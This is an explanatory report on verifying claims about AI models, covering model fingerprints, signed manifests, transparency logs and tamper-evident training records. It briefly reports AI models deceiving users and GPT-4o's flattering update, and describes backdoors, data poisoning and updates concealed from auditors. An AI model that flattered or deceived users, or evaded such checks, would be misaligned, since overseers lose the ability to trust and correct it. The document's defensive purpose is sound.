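# Model identity, secure training records and verifiable claims in AI oversight

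## What an overseer of AI must be able to check

Verifying an AI model means checking claims about it, such as how a developer trained it or how it scored on a test, with evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone. Regulators, auditors and business customers all need such checks, and most of them can reach the model only over the internet. They usually get a model card or system card instead, in which the developer describes the model and reports its test results. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) objects that model cards rest on self-reported data, which a reader cannot assume to be accurate if the publisher is malicious.

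Honest documents raise difficulties too. In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5, for general release. In the system card, Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model computes, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse. Anthropic found a low level of misbehavior, such as deceiving users, in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same.

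A customer who relies on that result for Fable 5 is relying on a test of a related system. The inference may well be sound, but the customer cannot check its premise. The two products also do not always perform alike. Anthropic says Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its safety classifiers (programs that screen for risky requests) do not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 when they do. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting a Mythos-class model or a lesser one under the same name.

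### Three questions

An overseer must be able to check which system was tested, and a model's name is not enough to establish this. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the word "configuration" for everything that may materially affect the behaviour under test: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's own), retrieval components, tools, filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the model's public name. It can also deliberately test a different configuration from the one it serves. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the underlying model met its bar. This is sensible to measure, but customers use a different configuration.

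An overseer must be able to check how a developer made a model, because a test only samples the model's behaviour and the training affects how much that sample is worth. A model trained on the test questions, for example, will get a good score that means little. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, add that a developer can hide a backdoor in the weights, where inspection will not find it, and can present a false or partial training set with little fear of exposure. They say competitive pressure, a milder motive, also tempts developers to under-report how much training and how many unplanned changes went into a product. Nobody can work out this history from the weights. Repeating the training would not reliably reveal it either, because the same code and data can yield different weights, and a large run costs too much to repeat.

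An overseer must be able to check whether a claim about an AI system is true of the system now in use. Ristea and Mavroudis split every claim that a system has some property into two assertions: that some configuration showed the property in an evaluation, and that the system a later user reaches is that configuration. The second assertion can be false even if the evaluation was flawless. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering to its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The label GPT-4o stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Aguirre and Millet describe a malicious case, in which an auditor correctly certifies one model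 and the provider then deploys another.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a developer could keep a flawless record of how it trained a model that it no longer serves.

### Where the programme came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed that AI developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and argument, a deliberately looser standard than mathematical proof. AI companies had by then published many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report made ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware. They included security features for AI chips and audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI, which standards bodies would develop with academia and industry. The report also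 cautioned that being able to verify claims would not by itself ensure responsible development, because some important claims cannot be verified and developers' incentives must still be aligned with the public interest.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) turned the aim into a concrete design for enforcing rules on very large training runs. (Chinchilla was a 2022 language model.) In this design, a prover trains models and wants to show compliance, and a verifier checks. Shavit assumed the prover to be a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply.

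Under the scheme, software built into each chip copies the piece of the model's weights in the chip's memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of it. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The prover keeps a transcript of the training, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and the two parties test whether that transcript would have produced the logged weights. Chip-producing countries track who owns the chips so that nobody can build up a hidden stock, and inspectors examine a random sample. Shavit estimated that with ten million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared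 with the 280 employed by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged that the scheme does not cover small training runs, that many chips already sold lack the necessary features, and that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, which is why the plan needs inspectors. Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems, and much of it remains unsolved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates this kind of training verification as requiring research and development. A field has nevertheless developed around the scheme. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) call this field AI Verification in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and count three major works from 2024 and 2025 that map its goals and open problems.

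### The basic tools

Almost every method in this field combines a few devices from cryptography and computer security.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a public algorithm computes from data. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that the common algorithm SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is one byte or many gigabytes, and that changing a single bit of the input gives a radically different result. NIST, the US standards agency, requires two further properties of an approved hash function: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given new output, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If a downloaded weights file has the same hash that the developer published, it is the developer's file, bit for bit. But a checkpoint's hash, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), "authenticates the file but reveals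 nothing about the process that produced it". Hashes also don't measure similarity, so an overseer can't use them to tell a trivially altered copy from an entirely different model.

A **commitment** is a published value that fixes data in advance without revealing them. A hash can serve as one. In Shavit's scheme, the chip stores only the hash of its weights, and the verifier can later demand the weights and check them against the hash, which no substitute will match. If the data are easy to guess, such as "passed" or "failed", an outsider could hash each possibility and compare, so the committing party first mixes in a secret random number. Cankaya and colleagues would hash all traffic in and out of a data centre and let an auditor challenge a random sample of the records afterwards. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges find at least one false record with probability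 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of finding one. A commitment proves that the data have not changed since it was published, but the data may have been false from the start, or a developer may have committed to ten versions of a record, planning to reveal the most convenient one.

A **Merkle root** is one hash that commits to many items. For eight files from a training record, the root is computed by hashing each file to get h1 to h8, then hashing those results in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, and repeating the pairing until one value is left.

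```
                     root
              /                \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose the developer has published the root and wants to prove to an auditor that file 4 is among the eight. The developer hands over file 4 and the hashes h3, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes file 4 to get h4, joins it with h3 to compute h34, joins h12 with h34 to compute h1234, and joins h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, file 4 was in the set, and the auditor has seen none of the other seven files. Each doubling of the set adds one hash to the proof, so a set of 1,024 items needs ten. The proof shows that a file is in the set but cannot show that the set is complete, because a file the developer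 never put into the tree leaves no trace there.

The holder of a secret key can mark data with a **digital signature**, which anyone can check using the matching public key. The signature shows that the key's holder approved exactly those data. It ties a claim to an identity, but the claim can still be false. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats false claims as a matter of reputation, since a consumer who catches an author in one can trust that identity less from then on. Someone who steals the key can also sign with it, and the owner can backdate a signed statement.

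A **transparency log** deals with the backdating. It is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove an entry undetected. The template is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the system in detail and notes that it could serve for any kind of data. The log is a growing Merkle tree, and its operator can give a short proof that an old version survives intact inside a new one. For a log that has grown from four entries to seven, the proof takes one extra hash. Someone can still enter a falsehood, but it becomes public and permanent, so interested parties can find it. The known weakness is that an operator can show different people different versions of the list. The newer design in the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates*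 (2026) makes this harder because other parties check the log's operation, sign the log as well and may keep copies.

An **attestation** is a signed statement by a person, program or chip about what somebody built or ran. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* standardises a remote form, in which a machine produces evidence about its own state, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a third party, such as a bank about to send data, uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. The strongest versions come from a **trusted execution environment** (TEE), a protected part of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. A TEE attests its initial state, its code and the integrity of the computation, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how an outsider could use this to confirm that a specific model produced a given output. The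 attestation covers only what ran inside the TEE, so it doesn't show whether the model is safe, how it got its weights, or whether the provider serves other customers from an unprotected machine. It also depends on trust in the chip's maker, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that it gives limited protection against skilled physical attacks.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalised the idea in 1985. According to IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof*, an honest prover must always be able to establish a true statement, and a dishonest prover must have only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. A provider could use such a proof to show that the weights behind a published hash produced a particular answer, while keeping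 the weights secret. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker, but computing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than computing the answer, though researchers have narrowed the gap over the last two years. The proof also covers only the statement proved, so even a valid proof is of little use to an auditor if the published hash belongs to a model that no auditor ever tested.

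### Who might defeat a check

How much of this machinery an overseer needs depends on whom the check must guard against. The mildest case is an honest mistake, such as an engineer attaching a table of results to the wrong checkpoint. Everyone involved wants the truth, so a hash recorded beside the results is enough to expose the error. A careless provider is harder to deal with. It changes prompts, filters or serving software during normal maintenance and does not tell the people who rely on old test results. Ristea and Mavroudis regard such changes as the baseline failure because they unintentionally break the link between a claim and the system it describes. Such a provider will usually cooperate if the check takes little effort, so signed and logged release records would solve much of the problem.

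Many companies host models that others developed, and a host can save money by serving a compressed copy, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original, under the original's name. The customer can't detect this with the developer's published hash, because the customer sees only the model's answers, not the file that the host loaded. The customer needs either evidence from the host's hardware or a way to recognise a model by its answers.

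A deceitful developer is the hardest opponent, since it writes the training record, holds the signing keys and runs the machines, so its signature on a record does not show that the record is true. It may also guess which questions an auditor will ask and tune a changed system to answer them as the old one did, which Ristea and Mavroudis call an adversarial concealed update. Useful evidence therefore has to come from something the developer does not control, such as a commitment made before it had a reason to lie, or a computation that outsiders repeat. Few existing checks provide such evidence. Of the four AI Assurance Levels by which Brundage and colleagues grade audits, the top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out material deception. If the developer is a state or has a state's help, attestations from hardware in its own data centre will probably not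 be enough on their own, according to the organisers of the AViD workshop.

The developer and the overseer both want to detect an outside intruder. If the intruder alters the weights after the developer has signed their hash, anyone who checks the weights against the hash will notice. An intruder who gets in earlier does more damage. Sharif's individual draft on signed records for AI models lists the insertion of malicious documents into training data as a threat and cites research on attacks that used about 250 of them. A developer who does not notice the insertion will commit to the poisoned data, sign it and log it, and every later check on the record will succeed.

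An overseer first needs a fixed identity for the model, then a training record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and then a check that the recorded training produced the weights. Hardware attestations, outside tests and proofs about single answers have something definite to refer to only after these steps are complete. Without those attestations, tests and proofs, nobody can connect a test result to the model now in use.

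## Giving a model an identity that claims can be attached to

A provider's servers use a public model name only to route a request, and the configuration that handles it can change while the name stays the same.

In April 2025, the system available under the name GPT-4o changed several times within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a newly trained version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to curb the model's flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. Someone who asked for GPT-4o that week could have reached the old version, the new one, or the new one with a corrective prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It counted five major updates to GPT-4o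 in ChatGPT since May 2024.

Ristea and Mavroudis also describe a case that involved regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the problem. It remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy. Without this information, a regulator can test the current system but cannot compare it with the one that caused the complaint.

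Conventional software has better references because engineers built them. An entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the affected versions of a product, and a published version does not change. Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, has several kinds of name, some more fixed than others. A branch name moves with each new change. A tag marks a fixed point by convention, though someone can still move or delete it. A commit identifier is a hash of the content, so it cannot refer to anything else. Dated model names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 are most like tags, because OpenAI documents them as fixed but outsiders cannot check that they are.

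### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis turn this difference into definitions. Let *I* be the set of identifiers and *S* the set of system configurations that matter for some class of claims. A resolution is a mapping

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

from each identifier to the configuration it leads to. The symbol ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere, for instance because the provider has retired the model. For hosted systems the result can depend on the time, the user, the region or the type of account, so they write *r*(*i*; *c*) for what identifier *i* leads to in circumstances *c*. The context *C* is the whole range of circumstances in which people want to rely on the identifier.

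An identifier *i* is stable over a context *C*, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. A claim about the system called *i*, meant for use in *C*, is bound if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥. The second condition is needed because an identifier that always resolves to ⊥ is also stable. Any other claim is unbound. An unbound claim may be true of the configuration that somebody tested, but nobody can use the identifier to find that configuration.

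Whether a claim is bound therefore depends on who wants to use it. For a researcher who repeats an experiment a month later, the context *C* has to cover that month. If a bank reads a safety test of a developer's own service and then buys the model through another company's cloud, *C* has to include both hosts. For an auditor who tests a model before release, *C* has to include both the private test version and the public one.

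A resolution fails when an identifier leads to "materially different" configurations, but the definitions leave it to judgment which differences are material. Most of the practical difficulty is in classifying changes that fall between a replaced fan in a data centre, which is not material, and new weights, which are.

### The study of OpenAI's system_fingerprint

OpenAI's older programming interface returns a short string called system_fingerprint with each answer. According to the documentation quoted in the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, the string "represents the backend configuration that the model runs with". Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, tells developers to check it for backend changes. The string could be a more precise identifier than the model's name, and Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it is.

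Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests to one name, with a fixed prompt, a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. All requests came from one account at one US address. Only the time varied, so any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

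| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

No name was stable, whether general or for a dated snapshot. Even the most stable, the May 2024 snapshot, returned 37 different fingerprints, the most common of which appeared in less than a fifth of the answers.

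The study counted fingerprints without measuring whether the answers changed with them, and OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the string, so these numbers do not show that OpenAI changed the weights of a two-year-old snapshot 37 times. A request that ran on a different type of chip might have returned a new string and the same answer. The overlaps between names suggest that the string does depend on the model. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name points to that snapshot. The two gpt-4.1 names shared 156, and no other pair shared any. But the string appears to depend on so much else that a user who sees a new one cannot tell what changed. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

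The open-source program vLLM, which serves models, also returns a field with that name. According to its documentation, the string by default contains the program's version, how the operator has divided the model among processors, and eight characters of a hash of settings that include the model and its compression. The operator can drop the part about processors, replace the whole string with any text, or leave it out, so a customer who receives the string still has to trust the operator.

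### From a folder of files to a signed identity

A model identity that outsiders can check has to start from data that they, or an auditor acting for them, can hash. The publisher must first decide what to include. A downloadable model is usually a folder that holds the weights, a file describing the architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. The same weights will behave differently with a different tokenizer, so a hash of the weights alone is seldom enough. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signed list covering the whole collection, because separate signatures can get out of sync and the user has to gather and match them. The folder doesn't include the rest of a hosted system's configuration, such as the system prompt and filters. If the provider wants to keep the prompt secret, it can include a cryptographic commitment to the prompt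 in the list and open that commitment only to an auditor.

Two people who hash the same folder must also get the same result, which requires fixed rules for order and format. The signing tool that *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* presents takes the files in alphabetical order of their full path. It can split a large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, of one gigabyte each by default, hash them in parallel and then hash the list of results:

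*H*( *H*(*C*₁) ‖ *H*(*C*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ) )

where ‖ means joining end to end. This value differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, and a different chunk size gives yet another value, so the publisher has to state the method along with the hash. The parties must also agree on what to leave out. IBM instructs users who check its Granite models to ignore two housekeeping items that Git creates, and to make sure that they have not added, removed or modified any other file.

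The publisher then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. For a small model it might look like this, with invented hashes:

```
config.json                          3f9a...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors     b81c...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors     07de...
tokenizer.json                       c452...
```

A root hash over the manifest gives the whole model one short identifier, which test reports and other documents can cite. Each file has its own entry in the manifest, so a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

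Hashing takes up most of the processing time. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* reports that a server with 128 virtual processors hashed the 27 gigabytes of Mistral-7B in about a second. The 2,276 gigabytes in the Llama-3.1-405B repository took about 32 minutes, because hashing slows sharply once the files no longer fit in the machine's memory. Signing added roughly half a second in each case. A company can easily do this once per release and again whenever a server loads the model.

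### Signing the manifest and logging the signature

Traditional signing requires the publisher to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore, a service built for open-source software, avoids this by using each key once. The publisher logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and the signing program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The program signs the manifest with the secret key, which nobody needs after the signing is finished. It sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, which returns a proof that it has recorded the entry. The publisher places the signature, certificate and proof in a small file beside the model.

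A user's program checks the signature, the account named in the certificate and the proof from the log. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares each result with the manifest. The check fails if any hash doesn't match. The whole process works offline and takes about six milliseconds, not counting the hashing.

An attacker who takes over the publisher's account, or a dishonest employee with signing rights, can still sign a malicious model. Account takeovers are a realistic danger, since researchers have found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* relies on the log to expose dishonest employees, because each signature made in the company's name leaves a public entry. The log only helps if the company reads it, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells publishers to watch for unexpected signatures.

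The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has turned this method into a common file format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature kept in a separate file, so publishers do not have to alter or repackage the model. The format works for any type of model and accepts Sigstore's one-time keys, a company's own certificates or plain keys. Accepting all three makes adoption easier, but a company that signs with its own key may leave no public trace, since Sigstore's documentation describes log entries only for signatures made through Sigstore. Outsiders would then lose the protection against backdating and secret extra versions.

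The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter the weights in between. It advises users to check the files immediately before loading them. The coalition also distinguishes three kinds of signed claim, each made in the name of a stated identity. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact about it, such as a test score. Model signing now mostly provides integrity claims. The manifest format can also hold the other two kinds, and Maruseac and colleagues plan to add fields for training data sources, hardware and compliance.

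### Who signs models today

A few large publishers have made signing routine. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue shows a badge on signed versions. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face, though it still describes the feature as experimental in its instructions. Red Hat's *Release Notes* announce support for signing and checking models in its commercial signing product.

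The sites where most people share models have moved more slowly. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the format has been integrated into Kaggle, Google's site for data and models, but it describes a prototype, in which Kaggle would automatically sign each model on upload in the name of the account that uploaded it. Hugging Face has an older feature that lets publishers sign their changes with personal keys, but when researchers counted, fewer than 2% of its models used it. The main repository for Python software once offered a similar option and withdrew it, partly because few publishers used it and partly because nobody could verify many of the signatures. Signing by default at upload looks more promising than asking volunteers to manage keys. But the signature would only establish which account uploaded a model, and the account's owner may not have trained it.

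All these schemes cover models that people download. The provider of a hosted model can at least publish a signed manifest of what it says it serves. Others can then use hardware attestations and outside tests to check that specific description.

### The same weights in another file

Two files can have different hashes even when most people would say they contain the same model. *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains that a file in the widely used Safetensors format has a header, which gives the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the raw numbers. A program that saves the same tensors in a different order produces a file with a different hash, although the model will compute exactly the same answers. For models of the Llama family, conversion to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also rearranges rows inside some of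 the tensors. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) discovered this in *modelDNA* when they tried to match converted files to their originals.

The remedy is to hash the model's weights instead of the file that stores them. The parties agree on names and an order for the tensors and on one way of writing each number, then put the weights into that form and hash the result. A model that is re-saved without loss then keeps its identity, while a conversion that rounds the numbers produces a new one. The design of Sigstore's signing tool allows for hashes of individual tensors, but version 1.1.1, released in October 2025, supports only hashes of whole files and pieces of files.

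*H-CRSPV* (Miao, Dai and Li, 2026), a system for approving model releases, records both a hash of the model file and a hash of the model's weights in a standard order. The file hash is convenient for checking downloads, and the weight hash stays the same if the file format changes. The prototype relies on whoever registers the model to confirm that both hashes describe the same weights. Anyone who has the weights can verify this by computing both hashes, but for a secret model, only an auditor with access could do so.

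### Compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. This changes the weights and may change the model's answers, so no standard format can or should give the original and quantized versions the same hash. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, also produces new weights. Each such version needs its own identity and a link to its source that records the source's hash and the tool and settings that made the change. The Coalition for Secure AI asks producers to sign every derived version and treats chains of these signatures as the second of its three maturity levels.

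Current practice falls well short of this. Hugging Face has an optional field where publishers can name the model they started from, but the site does not verify what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60% of the models there had no documented parent.

A signed link is only a claim by the signer. If the compression tool always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with the original weights can find out whether the claim is true by running the tool again and comparing hashes. Otherwise, an investigator can compare the two models' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights, at positions that depend only on each tensor's role, layer and size. It can then compare the same positions in two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are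 unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. On 15 real models with well-documented origins, the tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among its candidates, and it produced no false matches.

Such a score is strong evidence that one model descends from another, but weak evidence that it is a faithful copy. Bin Adil and Aamir report that fine-tuned versions of one base model typically have cosines of 0.99 or more with each other. Someone could therefore fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, compress the result, and present it as a plain compressed copy of the original, and the similarity score alone might not reveal the fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that deliberate evasion can defeat such methods. Statistical evidence can also be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous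 group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the usual 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the derivation, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

Merged models raise a further problem because their publishers combine several sources in several steps. Miao and colleagues consider a base model merged with two adapters, which are small sets of changes to the weights. A publisher could submit a valid proof of the arithmetic and valid signatures on every submitted part, yet omit the evidence for a required rounding or reordering step. A checker that examines only the submission will find nothing wrong. Their system therefore fixes the list of required steps before the publisher submits any evidence, and checks the submission against that list first. In their tests, a checker that examined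 only the submitted parts accepted all 36 incomplete releases. Their system rejected all of them and accepted six honest releases. Three simpler checkers that also held a complete list did equally well, so the protection comes from having the list. If whoever writes the list forgets a step, the system will not detect the omission.

### How much of the system to include

A model's identity can be defined too narrowly or too broadly. If it covered only the weights, OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt would have gone unrecorded, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would count as one system despite their different safeguards. If it covered everything, routine maintenance would make each test result obsolete within days, much as OpenAI's fingerprints kept changing while the model names stayed the same. Even including the current date in the system prompt would create a new identity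 every day, unless the provider hashed the template with the date left blank.

The provider can hash the weights, tokenizer, prompt, filters and software as separate items under one root hash, and each claim can list the items it depends on. When an item changes, only the claims that depend on it lapse. The auditor should draw up these lists at the time of the test, because a provider that later changes its filters will have a reason to call them immaterial.

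Some variation is still unavoidable. A large provider runs several types of chip and tests new settings on some of its users, so one name may refer to several configurations at once. The provider could publish each configuration's root hash and state which users receive it. The name would still be unstable across all users under Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, but an auditor could test every listed configuration and tie each result to a specific root hash.

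### An example with one model and two variants

Suppose a developer offers a hosted model called Heron. An auditor reports that Heron answers 40% of a set of hard virology questions with its system prompt and filters switched off, and refuses 98% of dangerous requests with both switched on. The auditor records that the virology score depends on the weights, tokenizer and serving software, and that the refusal rate depends on those three components plus the system prompt and filters. The developer later makes a compressed copy that is cheaper to serve and, separately, rewrites the original's system prompt. Each letter and number in the table stands for a hash.

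| Component | Heron as tested | Compressed copy | Heron with new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | W1 | W2 | W1 |
| Tokenizer | T1 | T1 | T1 |
| System prompt | P1 | P1 | P2 |
| Filters | F1 | F1 | F1 |
| Serving software | V1 | V1 | V1 |
| Root hash | R1 | R2 | R3 |

Someone who identifies Heron by its weights alone will see W1 in the last column and apply the 98% refusal rate to a system that nobody has tested. If they compare only the root hashes, they will see three unrelated systems and discard a virology score that still applies. With the separate items, the developer can give a short Merkle proof that W1, T1 and V1 are all under R3. This shows that the virology score still holds for the version with the new prompt, so the auditor has to repeat only the refusal test.

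Neither result carries over to the compressed copy. The developer may state in a signed record that a named tool made W2 from W1 at 4 bits, and the auditor may confirm this by running the tool again. This establishes where the copy came from, but the auditor still has to measure how often it refuses. If the developer had only saved the original weights in a different format, a hash of the numbers would still have been W1, and both results would still have applied. A hash of the file would have changed and led to needless retesting.

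### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash authenticates a file but does not show how the file was made. The Coalition for Secure AI states that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, since these depend on the training and the data. A signature also does not prove that the signer made the model. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had copied much of its model from another, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. If Llama3-V's publishers had signed its files, the signature would have been valid and every hash would have matched. To detect such copying, an overseer needs a training record that the developer could not have rewritten afterwards.

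## Keeping a training record that cannot be changed unnoticed

A training record is the account of how a developer made a model, including its data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Developers commonly collect it in experiment-tracking programs such as MLflow and Weights & Biases. Repeating the training would produce different weights, so nobody can regenerate a lost record. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* concludes that the original is the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from. But the developer controls the tracking database and can edit it after a lawsuit or an accident. An overseer needs to be able to detect such edits, and the record must stay credible for years.

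### What the record has to contain

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six groups of facts that a developer can tie to a particular run: data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware, and the run's times, logs and outputs.

The record needs a hash of each dataset exactly as the training program read it. A name such as "web crawl, spring 2026" could refer to many versions, and a dataset can change even if its sources and the training code stay the same, for instance when an engineer alters the rule that routes incoming documents. Hashes also help if someone later finds a problem in a dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, nobody could list all the image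 generators derived from it. If their developers had recorded dataset hashes, an investigator could have searched for those hashes.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can also poison a model by changing the order in which it receives its training data, or how the developer divides the data into training and test sets. (C2PA is an industry coalition best known for its standard for signed provenance data in photos and videos.) Training programs usually draw examples at random, and a number called the random seed determines the draw. An auditor who has the seed, the sampling code and the dataset can work out which examples the model received and when, and whether they included test questions.

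The record of the software environment should include the GPU driver and the libraries that let chips exchange results, because an update to either can change the outcome of training. Developers often start from a ready-made software image that its publisher patches from time to time, so the record should give the image's hash as well as its name.

Checkpoints divide a long training run into stretches that an auditor can examine separately. They also make it harder to invent a training history for finished weights, since the developer would have to invent plausible intermediate weights too.

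Tan and colleagues include the type of chip in their list but leave out the amount of computing used, which an auditor can use to look for missing runs. Suppose a developer's cluster ran 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and the recorded runs add up to 620,000. The auditor can then ask what the chips did for the other 280,000 chip-days.

Some of the missing time may have gone into abandoned or side runs. A developer might train a model several times and document only the run that looks best, or drop a run because the model behaved dangerously. A developer can also merge a side model's weights into the final product, or train the product to imitate the side model's answers. Either way, the side model's training data indirectly influence the product.

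The record should also cover fine-tuning after the main run, for the same reason. In C2PA, a fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with its own hash.

### Building the record step by step

Before training, the developer hashes every dataset and combines the results into a Merkle root *D*. To keep its choice of public datasets secret, it mixes a random number into each hash. The developer then computes the first entry of the record:

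*e*₀ = *H*( *D* ‖ number of datasets ‖ code ‖ settings ‖ seed ‖ environment ‖ *W*₀ )

Here *W*₀ is the hash of the starting weights, which are random numbers for a new model and an existing checkpoint for a fine-tuned one. The developer signs *e*₀ and sends it to a transparency log that someone else operates. Training begins only after the log returns a dated proof that it holds the entry. If an auditor suspects the developer would pick a convenient seed, the auditor can contribute a random number to the seed after the developer has committed to the data.

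During training, the developer adds an entry at each checkpoint:

*e*ₖ = *H*( *e*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *W*ₖ ‖ *B*ₖ ‖ computing used so far )

*W*ₖ is the hash of the new checkpoint, and *B*ₖ is the hash of the list of examples used since the previous one. Each entry contains the one before it, so a change to an early entry alters every later one. The developer also adds an entry if the run crashes and restarts from an older checkpoint, or if an engineer changes the learning rate during the run. To save effort, the developer can collect many entries in a Merkle tree and log one root every hour. Anyone who controls the record can still rewrite the current hour's entries, so the interval should be short.

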